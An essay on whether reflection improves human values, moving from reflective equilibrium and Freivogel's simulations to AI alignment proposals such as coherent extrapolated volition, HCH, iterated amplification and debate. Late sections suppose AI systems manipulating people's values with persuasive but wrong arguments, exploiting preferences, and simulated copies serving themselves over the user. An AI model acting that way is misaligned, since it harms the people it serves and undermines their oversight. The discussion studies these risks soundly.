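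Economists have had a similar dispute about how to advise people who choose badly. A common approach treats departures from standard rationality as mistakes and reconstructs what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this models each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. An adviser could then look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside them.

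This avoids the odd psychology, but coherence rarely identifies the mistake. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends choosing some axioms in advance, such as the rule against circular preferences. Few people would object to that rule, but when someone's preferences form a circle, it doesn't show which one is the mistake.

### Three tests for a teenager who wants to kill everyone

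One commenter on Zhu's button post asked how anyone could tell whether the teenager who wants to kill everyone is mistaken about what he wants. The commenter considered three everyday tests: whether the desire depends on a false belief, whether someone could talk him out of it, and whether he would regret it later.

All three work on Frank's card debt as most people would understand it, but the teenager's case is harder. Frank kept the debt because he hadn't compared the interest rates, an adviser could change his mind with a little arithmetic, and a year later he would be glad to have paid it off.

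Looking for a false belief works if someone wants to kill everyone only because he thinks the moon is made of green cheese, since a moon rock could prove him wrong. Few wants depend so clearly on a belief that can be checked. If his reason is that life contains more misery than happiness, he might accept every survey of how happy people are and still think that one hour of agony outweighs ten years of contentment. No survey could show that he had weighed them wrongly. Or the surveys might change his mind about misery, and the next day he might want to kill everyone because humans are ruining the planet. In that case, his belief about misery was probably an excuse. Looking for a false belief also reveals no mistake in Caligula, whose factual beliefs are all true.

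Persuasion has a different weakness. The commenter pointed out that some people can be talked into almost anything, so a change of mind may depend more on the persuader's skill and the listener's weak points than on what the listener wanted. Someone who talks the teenager out of killing everyone might also be able to talk a gentler boy into it. Counting only fair persuasion would require a way to tell it from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann tried to define overriding someone's values by how badly the person then acts according to his reward function, so we would need to know what the teenager wants before we could use their definition to decide which persuasion was fair. A failure to persuade him wouldn't prove much either, because a person in an epistemic pit also resists good arguments.

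We can't judge by his regret if he kills everyone, including himself. If he survives, he may have changed too much for his opinion to count. The commenter imagined rewiring his own brain so that he wanted only to make paperclips. He wouldn't regret it, because there would be far more paperclips. His former self would have been appalled, so perhaps we should ask what someone would think if he hadn't changed.

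That doesn't work either. Suppose tiny robots in the commenter's brain are slowly turning him into a paperclip maker, and he removes them. He seems to be protecting his values, although the paperclip maker he would have become would object. Now suppose a part of his own brain will make him self-centred and hungry for power once he becomes powerful enough, and he could have it removed first. The commenter couldn't say whether this would protect his values or damage them. He will probably be glad of his choice whether he removes it or keeps it and becomes a tyrant.

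## Where reflection ends, and whether it depends on where it began

If the commenter would be glad of whichever choice he made, his later approval can't show which was right. Many moral philosophers would look instead at how he reached his views. They think moral views are justified when a person has revised them until they fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

### Rawls's procedure

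John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments made when the usual causes of error are absent. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, list Rawls's conditions: the person wants to get the answer right, is calm, feels fairly confident, and has nothing to gain or lose by the verdict. Rawls also remarked that people hold considered judgments at every level of generality, not only about particular cases (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*).

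The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, he tries giving up each in turn and asks which set of views is more plausible as a whole. He may revise any of his views, including judgments he was sure of.

In 1979 Norman Daniels, another American philosopher, emphasised a third ingredient, a person's background theories, for instance about human psychology or what morality does for a society. These theories limit which principles the person can accept. Without them, he could choose whatever principles matched his judgments. He stops revising when no further change would improve the fit among all three, though a new case or argument can lead him to start again.

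### One bias, two equilibria

Suppose Frank joins a committee that awards grants from a hardship fund at the warehouse. Half the workers grew up in the town, as he did, and half are migrants. He thinks any worker whose house has burned down should get a grant. He would also give a grant to a local whose child is seriously ill, but not to a migrant in the same situation. He is calm and confident about this, he wants to be fair, and he isn't applying for money himself, so Rawls's conditions don't exclude his favouritism.

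Frank first considers the principle that any worker in serious trouble should get a grant. It fits three of his four judgments but conflicts with his refusal to help the migrant with the sick child. He had assumed migrants could rely on their relatives, but learns that most have no family nearby. He also believes that people tend to take their own group's troubles more seriously than other people's. Both beliefs give him reason to distrust the refusal, so he drops it.

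Suppose Frank had started with the same four judgments but considered the principle that the fund should help only locals in serious trouble. This also fits three of the four, but not his willingness to help the migrant whose house burned down. If he believes that a town owes more to people who have spent their lives there, he may decide that photographs of the fire made him sentimental, and drop that judgment instead.

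| Who asks for a grant | Frank's starting judgment | With the impartial principle | With the principle that favours locals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, sick child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local, house fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Migrant, house fire | Yes | Yes | No |
| Migrant, sick child | No | Yes | No |

Frank changes one judgment in each case and ends with views that fit together equally well. Reflection removes his bias in one case and completes it in the other. More time wouldn't bring the two outcomes together, because he has finished reflecting in both cases. The result depends on which principle he tried first and on what else he believed when he tested it.

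### Putting numbers on the procedure

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. The model contains a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences he accepts, and his theory is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same list. The model scores the combination:

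score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Each of the three measures has a maximum of 1.

Account measures how well the theory matches the person's commitments. It equals 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. D goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. Systematicity is higher when a theory implies a lot from few principles, and a theory with a single principle scores 1. Faithfulness equals 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of starting commitments that the person has abandoned or reversed, so adding new commitments doesn't lower it.

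The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls and the number of combinations is finite, so the process always stops.

Frank's problem can be represented in the model by six sentences, one for each of the four cases and one for each of the two principles. With the weights Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), the two principles score equally well, so the program would pick one at random.

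Suppose it picks the impartial principle. Frank can keep his refusal to help the migrant with the sick child as an exception. One sentence in six then conflicts with his theory, so account is 1 − (1/6)² = 0.972 and faithfulness is 1. If he gives up the refusal, account is 1 and faithfulness is 0.972, so which option is better depends only on how the two are weighted.

| Weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness | Score if he keeps the refusal | Score if he gives it up |
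|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

Frank gives up the harmful judgment when account has more weight than faithfulness and keeps it when account has less. In the last row, his best-scoring position contains a contradiction, so Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't call it an equilibrium.

With a low weight on faithfulness, Frank cares less about his starting judgments, which makes his prejudice easier to correct but also makes him easier to corrupt. If the program had picked the principle that favours locals, the same arithmetic would have led him to give up his judgment that the migrant who lost his house should get help.

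Whether a judgment survives reflection also depends on how well it connects with the person's other views. In one example that Beisbart and colleagues ran, the starting commitments contradicted one another. Three followed from a single principle and the fourth fitted badly with the rest, so the program dropped the fourth. A man with one stray prejudice might lose it in this way. But if his politics, his religion and most of his opinions about his neighbours all express the prejudice, he is more likely to keep it and lose a sympathy that conflicts with it.

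Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium protects people's starting views, according to Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights, including the weight given to staying faithful to those views. They leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the right ones vary with the topic, or whether each person may set their own. If Frank sets his own, his attachment to his old opinions will probably influence how much weight he gives to staying faithful to them.

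Background theories could break the tie between his two principles. Beisbart and colleagues suggest adding a fixed theory that the person's other views mustn't contradict. If that theory implies that a worker's birthplace is irrelevant, he can keep only the impartial principle. But then whoever chose the theory has settled the question for him.

### Do people who start apart end up together?

Andreas Freivogel, a philosopher at the University of Bern, used the same model to test whether people with different starting points converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions. He counted only the best outcomes, in which the score was as high as possible and the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

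About half of the 26,000 starting positions led to at least one such outcome, and about three-quarters of those led to exactly one. In 2,444 pairs, both starting positions led to exactly one outcome, and in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) the outcome was the same.

Because identical views are a demanding standard, Freivogel also checked whether two people could combine their views without contradiction. At the start, 7 per cent of pairs were compatible in this sense, compared with 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase has little to do with people's views becoming more alike, because the procedure removes contradictions within each person's views, and anyone who holds contradictory views is incompatible with everyone. Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

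In another test, Freivogel took 30 sets of logical relations and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each. Typically about 870 of these positions led to one of the best outcomes, but they reached only about 22 different ones. So reflection narrows the possibilities a great deal, and people can't use it to justify whatever they happened to think beforehand. But for every sentence, at least one starting position led to an equilibrium that included it and at least one led to an equilibrium that included its negation.

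Freivogel doesn't find this alarming, because the people in his simulations never meet, and he expects that real people who noticed such sharp disagreement would reconsider. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model to study when a whole community would reach a shared equilibrium. Even though they ensured that each member reached an equilibrium individually, they found it "surprisingly difficult" to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

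Neither result bears directly on whether reflection makes people kinder. Freivogel's sentences have no content, so none is about cruelty or generosity. But the simulations count against the assumption that reflection must lead everyone to the same conclusions, as Smith once hoped it would for fully rational people.

Real reflection may be less orderly than the model. Frank's list of relevant sentences isn't fixed, since he can always think of a new kind of case. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises the possibility that a person's final views depend on the order in which he hears the arguments. He might also never settle, and drift from one position to another as he goes back over the same arguments.

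### Killing at random

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath considered a less familiar fault than Frank's favouritism. Someone starts from the judgment that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could be calm, sincere and confident, and have nothing to gain, so Rawls's conditions wouldn't exclude the judgment. He could then keep it and revise everything that conflicts with it until his views were coherent.

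Kelly and McGrath compared him with someone who begins studying fruit flies with baseless assumptions about them. If this person applies the best scientific methods properly, he will have to correct those assumptions. They thought reflective equilibrium offers no such guarantee. They argued that the method can justify anything only if some of the starting judgments are already reasonable, and that something other than the method has to show which ones. They thought how to identify those judgments was the more interesting question.

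Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that a view can seem absurd to us and still be possible to justify, so the method isn't discredited just because the killer's view might survive it. They also think Kelly and McGrath made the killer's task look far too easy. He would have to take account of all his relevant commitments, the philosophical arguments against him and what he knows about the world, and do so in the company of other people. They consider it extremely unlikely that his judgment would survive.

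They would even drop Rawls's conditions on starting judgments, because a hesitant or partial judgment may contain something worth keeping, as a mother's special concern for her own child does. They add that excluding judgments in advance could make the method less able to criticise and revise people's views.

The reply about the size of the task seems right for nearly everyone. A man who believed in random killing would presumably also love some of the people he might kill, object to being killed himself, and be unable to explain why random killing was required when deliberate killing was not. But these difficulties come from his other attitudes, so Caligula, who has no such attitudes, could take account of every argument and still not change.

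In practice, Frank's bias is more worrying than the killer's because so many people share it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt rely partly on other people to expose a bad judgment. If Frank's neighbours also think migrants should come last, discussing it with them will probably make him surer of that view.

### Which ideal self?

Zhu's button would let someone continue this process far beyond the point any human has reached. Some philosophers hold that a person should value whatever an ideal version of that person would value, so it matters a great deal how we specify that version. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at the AI company Anthropic, was attracted to this view but came to doubt that it could give people an authoritative standard. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and he found no neutral way to choose among them.

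The problem wouldn't arise for a robot with its goal written in one part of its program. A helper could read the goal and then improve the robot's knowledge and intelligence without changing it. But Carlsmith thinks a human being's beliefs, wants and habits of thought are thoroughly tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to untangle them and determine what the person's values are, so we can't start by telling the helper to leave those values alone.

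Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a world full of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and can't explain why in terms that today's Carlsmith would understand. The patterns probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake. It would give the same warning whether it had discovered something precious or turned into an alien with human ancestry, so Carlsmith can't tell from the warning which has happened.

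A less exotic example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had helped her see the truth, so she has to decide whether her ideal self has read it.

She could try to answer by imagining an ideal self who has all the relevant information. This corrects simple mistakes, such as drinking a glass of petrol thinking it is gin. But information alone doesn't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. The result may also depend on whether she reads the novel before or after spending a year as a nurse.

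She could instead rely on her present opinions about how to reflect. These may also conflict, and if they are the final standard, she can never be wrong about how to reflect. Or she could ask how her ideal self would want her to be idealised, but that is circular. Her ideal self would probably approve of whatever process had produced it, as the commenter's paperclip maker would.

Any stopping point looks arbitrary too. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking about a question for a thousand years, and wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a proposal in which a person answers questions with the help of copies who have the same help, is another of many candidate procedures.

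Carlsmith allows that most of these procedures might lead to similar values. Even if they don't, their results may overlap a good deal. He doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call those mistakes without knowing which version to trust where they disagree. But this agreement may depend on the values he starts with. He already dislikes torturing cats, and the ideal versions of someone who enjoys it might agree on something worse.

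Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose how far to defer to any ideal self, and that they partly create their values by choosing. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain in *Harry Potter*. Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self and its values. But if Frank learned that long reflection would make him care about migrants as much as locals, he could likewise decide that he didn't want to be that person.

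One commenter on Carlsmith's essay preferred small steps, in which people would first remove obvious dangers and pressures, then let each slightly improved version of themselves choose the next improvement. This seems wiser than jumping straight to a brain the size of a galaxy. But the commenter admitted that this approach becomes less useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems, and that even the easy early steps involve judgments about what matters.

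### People who would rather not reflect

Wei Dai worries that many people will not want to begin reflecting. He thinks people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on the status competitions they are in. Some of these competitions may give people a reason to freeze their views and avoid further reflection.

Suppose Frank's friends admire him for standing up for locals. If he changes his mind about the fund, he loses their respect, and he may lose some just by admitting that he is reconsidering. He could gain respect by announcing that no argument will ever move him, and gain even more if his friends could see that he meant it. With Zhu's button, he could make the announcement true. Rawls's procedure wouldn't stop him, because it describes how to reflect but doesn't force anyone to do it.

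Dai put his question to someone who had proposed that an AI should work out what people ought to value from the standards they implicitly use when they reflect. The proposer replied that the AI would follow only correct reasoning from those standards and ignore distortions such as the desire for status. The proposer thought it would be much riskier to simulate a whole person and let the simulation think, because the simulation would keep all of the person's biases.

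This answer works if the AI can tell which of Frank's attitudes are standards and which are distortions. Loyalty to his own people could be either, and an observer would have the same trouble classifying it as deciding whether Leo's refusal was a mistake. If loyalty is one of Frank's deepest standards, reasoning correctly from it might preserve his bias.

Carlsmith's favourite idealisation is a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time. He expects the ghost would gradually lose interest in how the world regards Joe Carlsmith, who would look like one small creature among billions. A reader asked why anyone else should imagine their ideal self this way, unless some fact about how people ought to reflect required it. A person who cares a lot about status could imagine a ghost that still cares about it.

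Another commenter pointed out that reflection is riskier for people who are more confident in what they already believe, because they might lose something that now seems to them worth fighting for. Someone without firm views has little to lose by thinking longer. By this reasoning, a confident bigot has a better excuse for refusing to reflect than a decent person who is unsure.

### How much agreement is needed?

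Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill weighed the prospects for moral agreement in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. People in a richer future could have far more time to reflect and much better advice, which favours convergence. They might also spend more of their wealth on ethical aims once they could satisfy their selfish wants cheaply. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted that most people would both arrive at the right moral view and act on it. They suspected that people agree today partly because almost every moral view recommends the same useful things, such as health and prosperity, and that the views will recommend different things when technology lets people pursue exactly what they value.

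The two versions of Frank show how this could happen. They agree about every local worker, so nobody in a town without migrants would notice that their principles differed. They might serve on the committee together for years, each thinking the other fair-minded, and discover the difference only when the warehouse began recruiting abroad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill saw more hope in compromise. People with different values often care most about different things, so each can give up what matters less to them to get more of what matters most. The two also warned that threats could spoil such bargains, because someone who can get their way by threatening others has little reason to compromise.

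In a later essay on what he calls human-like philosophy, Carlsmith suggests that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value. His example is someone deciding whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral concepts to this case, and two people who shared those concepts might extend them differently, even after long reflection. When people disagree, it isn't always clear whether they started with different concepts or extended the same ones in different ways.

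He doesn't think this has to be a disaster. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest on every occasion that matters. When a case is so strange that people can't agree whether a concept applies, less may be at stake. His example is someone who values life and comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer program. It may not count as alive, and even if it does, it may have little of what made life seem valuable.

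Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Someone who reflects with the help of far cleverer advisers has to rely on them having the same idea as he does of what counts as manipulating him, including in situations he can't understand.

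## What proposals to amplify human judgment would preserve

Some AI safety researchers want to build advisers of this kind out of human judgment. One reason is a weakness in how AI systems are often trained. Developers show people several answers, ask which is best, and train the system to produce more like it. This works for a joke or a short email. But a shop owner rating a lease drafted by an AI may not notice a clause that could ruin her, though she would after a year of studying property law. Nobody can wait a year for every rating, so researchers have looked for ways to work out what she would say after that year of study.

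The other reason is that nobody can write down everything people want. An AI wouldn't need a complete list if it aimed at whatever people would conclude after thinking well. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity.

If Hume was right, though, a year of study would improve the shop owner's judgment of leases and leave her values as they were. An AI trained on her verdicts would serve those values, good or bad.

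### What everyone would agree on

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would start from the minds of living people and predict how they would develop under these conditions. It would then look for wishes the predicted people agreed on and act on those.

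Knowing more and thinking faster would correct Frank's mistakes about money. Making him more like the person he wishes to be would help his brother Dan only if Frank already wishes to be warmer. Growing up further together might help Dan more, because it would give Frank the kind of experience he missed by never covering a shift. It could also make Frank colder, depending on how people treated one another in the AI's model.

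Requiring agreement offers some protection even if Frank stays selfish. He and Greg each want the world's money for themselves, so neither wish would win general support. But a prejudice that most people share, for instance against a small minority, could survive both the reflection and the search for agreement. Yudkowsky's proposal also describes an aim without explaining how to build an AI that pursues it.

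### One person with all the time they need

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to state such an aim precisely. He began with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The modelled person would have a very powerful computer and as much time to think as they wanted, and would eventually produce a utility function for the AI to maximise. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That definition is exact, but nobody could finish the count, and the AI would likewise have to estimate the utility function.

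Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every mathematical model of a brain will be wrong somewhere, and an error too small to notice in a conversation might matter a great deal after a million years of simulated thought. Even a perfect model of Caligula might produce a utility function that rewards torture.

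In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares two things that a person could judge after reflecting:

U(w) = how good the person would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

U′(a) = how good the person would judge the action a to be, after the same process

Christiano thinks actions may be easier to judge than whole worlds. To compare whole worlds, people might have to think for so long that they became very different. To guide an AI's next action, they need only be as wise as the AI, since a consequence it can't foresee can't affect its choice. He also expects an AI to act sensibly while it is unsure what people would conclude.

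Suppose Frank wins a million dollars in a lottery, and an AI of this kind must either buy him a yacht today or put the money in the bank. The AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Frank would rate the yacht at 10 after reflecting, and a 30 per cent chance that he would rate it at 0. He would rate waiting at 8 either way. The yacht has an expected rating of 7, so the AI waits. It would buy the yacht only if it were more than 80 per cent sure that Frank would still want it. The AI's uncertainty protects Frank from a rash purchase, but Dan gets something only if Frank would want to give him something after reflecting.

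### A billion Franks and a million dollars

In HCH, which Christiano described in 2016, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the same machine. He can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Each copy divides its question into smaller ones, passes them down, and combines the answers that come back. Christiano called HCH the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

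Suppose each Frank works for one day and can ask questions of ten others, and there are ten levels. The total is 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion Franks. Together they do about three million years of thinking, though none of them thinks for more than a day. A participant in an online discussion of HCH guessed that an arrangement of this size could start out knowing no calculus and discover general relativity, given the right person and an efficient way for the copies to refer to one another's work, but said that most people were less optimistic.

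Frank asks how to spend his million dollars. He is thinking of a $300,000 yacht, so he asks one copy what yachts cost to run and another what the rest of the money would earn. The first copy sends further copies to price moorings, insurance and repairs, and reports $30,000 a year. The second finds that $700,000 at 4 per cent would earn $28,000. Running the yacht would therefore use all his interest and another $2,000 a year. A third copy remembers that Frank gets seasick. Frank decides to hire a boat for one weekend to see whether he likes it.

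The copies have corrected several decision errors, because any Frank can see them once he looks at a small enough piece of the problem. But if Frank thinks all financial advisers are crooks, a billion copies of him think so too, and a mistake they all share is harder to catch.

The copies might also discover that people who give money away tend to be happier. Frank might then pay for Dan's car repair to cheer himself up, and stop paying if it didn't work. Whether he should care about Dan for Dan's own sake is a separate question, which the copies would consider only if one of them raised it.

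With a billion of them, one probably would. Suppose each Frank has a one-in-a-million chance of asking the question during his day. About 1,100 copies will ask it, but most of them are near the bottom, pricing ropes and paint. The question reaches the top only if every Frank in between thinks it worth passing on. If each passes it on with probability r, the expected number of times it reaches the top is:

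(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 + 10r + (10r)² + … + (10r)⁹)

| Chance that each Frank passes the question on | Expected number of times it reaches the top |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 20% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

If Frank usually ignores the subject, more thinking barely helps. If he has a 10 per cent chance of taking it seriously at each step, adding ten levels would require ten billion times as many Franks and would only double the first figure in the table. If he takes it seriously half the time, the subject will probably reach the top. In either case, Frank then has to address it with advice from other Franks.

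### What gets lost when copies divide the work

Supporters of HCH hope that many copies of a person, each thinking briefly, can match one person thinking for a long time. One supporter gave the example of choosing where to live, where some copies could check each neighbourhood's safety, others could check prices, and others could compare the reports. Another participant replied that HCH is more like an infinite bureaucracy than a person thinking for a long time, and that it works only for problems that divide into parts.

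Caring about a brother may be hard to divide into smaller tasks. In a related argument, Wei Dai said that skilled translators know things about a language that they can't put into words and can only apply to whole sentences, so a translator who sees only a fragment can't use that knowledge. Dai thought the same might be true of understanding what somebody wants and helping them get it. Christiano accepted that dividing tasks would lose some abilities, but he hoped the system could make up for them by learning from outside sources.

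Frank's guilt might get lost in the same way. He felt it when Dan stood in front of him and asked for $300. A copy who has to calculate the expected return on a small loan to a relative has no reason to feel guilty, so the whole arrangement could be more selfish than Frank.

Yudkowsky objects more generally in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that a system doesn't necessarily have good aims just because each of its parts does. He compares this with the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. The answers can contain knowledge that the man lacks, and HCH's output could likewise serve aims that no copy has.

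HCH might even settle on a bad answer that perpetuates itself. If copies can question one another in a loop, more than one set of answers may fit the definition. A critic imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. The copies would still fit the definition, because each would answer as the person would after consulting the others. One respondent conceded that where such solutions exist, someone has to rule them out.

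### Copies that look after themselves

Christiano credits Dai with another complication. If selfishness is among the values people keep after reflecting, an idealised copy may look after itself instead of the person it is supposed to help.

The Frank who prices moorings spends a dull day helping another Frank decide about a yacht that the first will never sail. If he cares only about his own comfort, he may guess a figure and rest instead. A copy with influence over a powerful AI could do more harm by telling it to make the simulated Frank's life pleasant and ignore the Frank who asked the question. HCH therefore works properly for Frank only if his copies care about the original's comfort as much as their own, or are more generous to him than he was to Dan.

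An AI could instead predict what Frank would say if he never realised he was a copy. This might keep the copies working, but their advice would depend on a false belief about their own situation, which they might correct if they thought more.

### Training and debate

No one can employ a billion copies of a person, so Christiano proposed approximating them with machine learning. In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from several copies of a weak AI system. Developers train the system to reproduce the assisted person's answers, and the person then works with copies of the improved system. After many rounds, the system should give roughly the answers that a person with a lot of help would give. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried a version of this on simple algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

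Values can enter this process through two people. Christiano imagines an overseer, such as a Google engineer, who trains the system to be helpful, and a user who later asks it for help. The overseer's values affect what counts as helping, while the user's values determine what the help is for. Training a kinder overseer wouldn't make Frank any kinder, and Christiano doesn't think highly trained supervisors could take the place of users.

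Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell discussed another approach, debate, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving and Askell hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could choose correctly between arguments she couldn't have thought of herself. They recognised that this depends on how well people judge, and proposed experiments in which people would also play the debaters.

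Suppose Frank judges a debate between two systems about how to spend his million dollars. One recommends a house with a pool, and the other recommends a clinic that would save forty lives. The first system wins without lying, by admitting that the clinic would save those lives but pointing out that Frank will never meet the patients. Debate can reveal false claims about the clinic, but the judge still decides how much forty lives matter.

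The judge's values can also affect which question the debaters answer. Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, argued that a judge who wanted what was best for the world might reward a debater for ignoring a minor question and describing a cancer treatment instead. By the same reasoning, Frank might reward a debater for a good investment tip.

### How many people would be safe with the button?

People discussing Zhu's button disagreed widely about how many people could safely receive so much power. Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 people alive would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. He held this view loosely and wouldn't have been surprised if the number were below ten, or zero. One commenter put the number at more than 1 per cent of people, or over 70 million.

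The commenter asked Zhu why the ordinary world makes philosophical progress. Perhaps many people produce ideas and others adopt the best ones. Perhaps better views win in competition, or old people die and younger ones start with less baggage. The amplified person could keep any of these processes going by creating many new thinkers, letting people compete and accepting the winners' views, or passing power to the next generation. The commenter thought more than 10 per cent of people would do something like this, and more than 1 per cent would let the world continue deliberating as it does now. They could also make some easy improvements, such as preventing a nuclear war.

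Zhu replied that people need a good philosophical foundation before they can be trusted to make further progress. He thought that if any religious leader received the power, the whole world would probably stay religious forever. But he conceded that if about 100 people passed his test, giving power to the hundredth would probably be better than leaving things as they were. Someone else suggested that the number would depend on details, such as whether the person first heard a five-minute lecture on the danger of fixing their values too early. Zhu doubted that the lecture would help much. He expected most people who tried to work out what they would think after more reflection to get stuck in mistaken beliefs without noticing.

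All these numbers are guesses, and the disagreement is partly about what a safe person would do. Zhu wanted somebody who could reason well when nobody could resist them. Many of the commenter's safe people would choose to keep letting others influence them. That standard seems much easier to meet. It doesn't require their values to improve, but it does require restraint from the beginning. Frank can now make everyone cover his shifts, and to give that up he would have to care about something other than his own comfort.

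The commenter who expected 90 per cent of people to achieve their goals after amplification was more optimistic than either of them, but only about how things would turn out for the person with the power.

### Whether new power would corrupt people's values

Dai thinks even a person with good values might not keep them. He compares people to image-recognition programs, which work well on the kinds of pictures they learned from but can fail badly on unfamiliar pictures or ones altered to fool them. He suspects that human values make sense only in a small range of situations and produce nearly random answers outside it.

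An AI sincerely trying to help could push people outside that range. It might give them new powers faster than they could mature morally, offer them pleasures far more addictive than video games, or answer their requests for moral arguments with ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai points out that an AI searching for whatever people would like most may in effect be searching for cases where their preferences go wrong.

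One participant asked how a person's values could be wrong about what that person values. He thought he would be indifferent between two situations completely alien to him. Dai admitted he had no formal answer, but he thought values learned in familiar situations as a child were less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thought random reactions to alien situations were more like the values caused by the cosmic ray.

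Someone else argued that reflection is the real danger and gut feeling the safeguard. A person may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people, even though he instinctively feels that he shouldn't. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious, few people would have a reliable feeling about whether to switch it off, and leaving it running could also be a mistake. He came to think that people should use instinct and reasoning to check each other, though both can be wrong in the same direction.

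Christiano agreed that some situations make people behave badly, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described his disagreement with Dai as a mild one about which problems were more important and easier to make progress on. He continued to work on building AI systems that try to do what people want.

Christiano also defended using idealised people. Dai had suggested putting simulated people in a safe, familiar environment with others, and letting a powerful AI take its goals from what they concluded. One researcher worried that people there would lack important experiences. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, changed his mind about waterboarding after undergoing it, though he must already have known it was very unpleasant. Christiano answered that these people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views,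 and Dai added that they could wait until they were ready for it.

This reply works for people who know roughly what they are missing. Frank thought he already knew how his colleagues treated people who covered for them, so he didn't expect to learn anything from an evening shift. Even an idealised Frank who could choose any experience might not choose to work that shift.

Other people's AI systems may also try to change Frank's values. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage because they can easily check whether their target has started doing what they want, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. Frank could block all outside messages, but he would then lose most of his chances to learn from other people. Someone certain of a simple set of values loses less by doing this than someone still unsure, so competition between AI systems might favour people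 who have stopped reflecting.

In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), Jan Kulveit pointed out that people are in conflict with themselves before anyone interferes, so an AI that tries to serve a person's values has to deal with conflicting wishes. Asking him how he wants to settle the conflict may not resolve it, because he can have conflicting wishes about that too. Frank, for example, dreads losing money but also feels guilty about Dan. HCH would amplify whichever feeling guides his answers, and he may find it easier to give reasons for the dread than for the guilt.

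### What the experiments have measured

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Owain Evans and colleagues tried to predict people's considered judgments. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so they wanted to combine a few with many quick ones. They gathered 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates or judged whether political statements were true. They tested several prediction methods but concluded that their data had serious limitations and that a good test would need more work.

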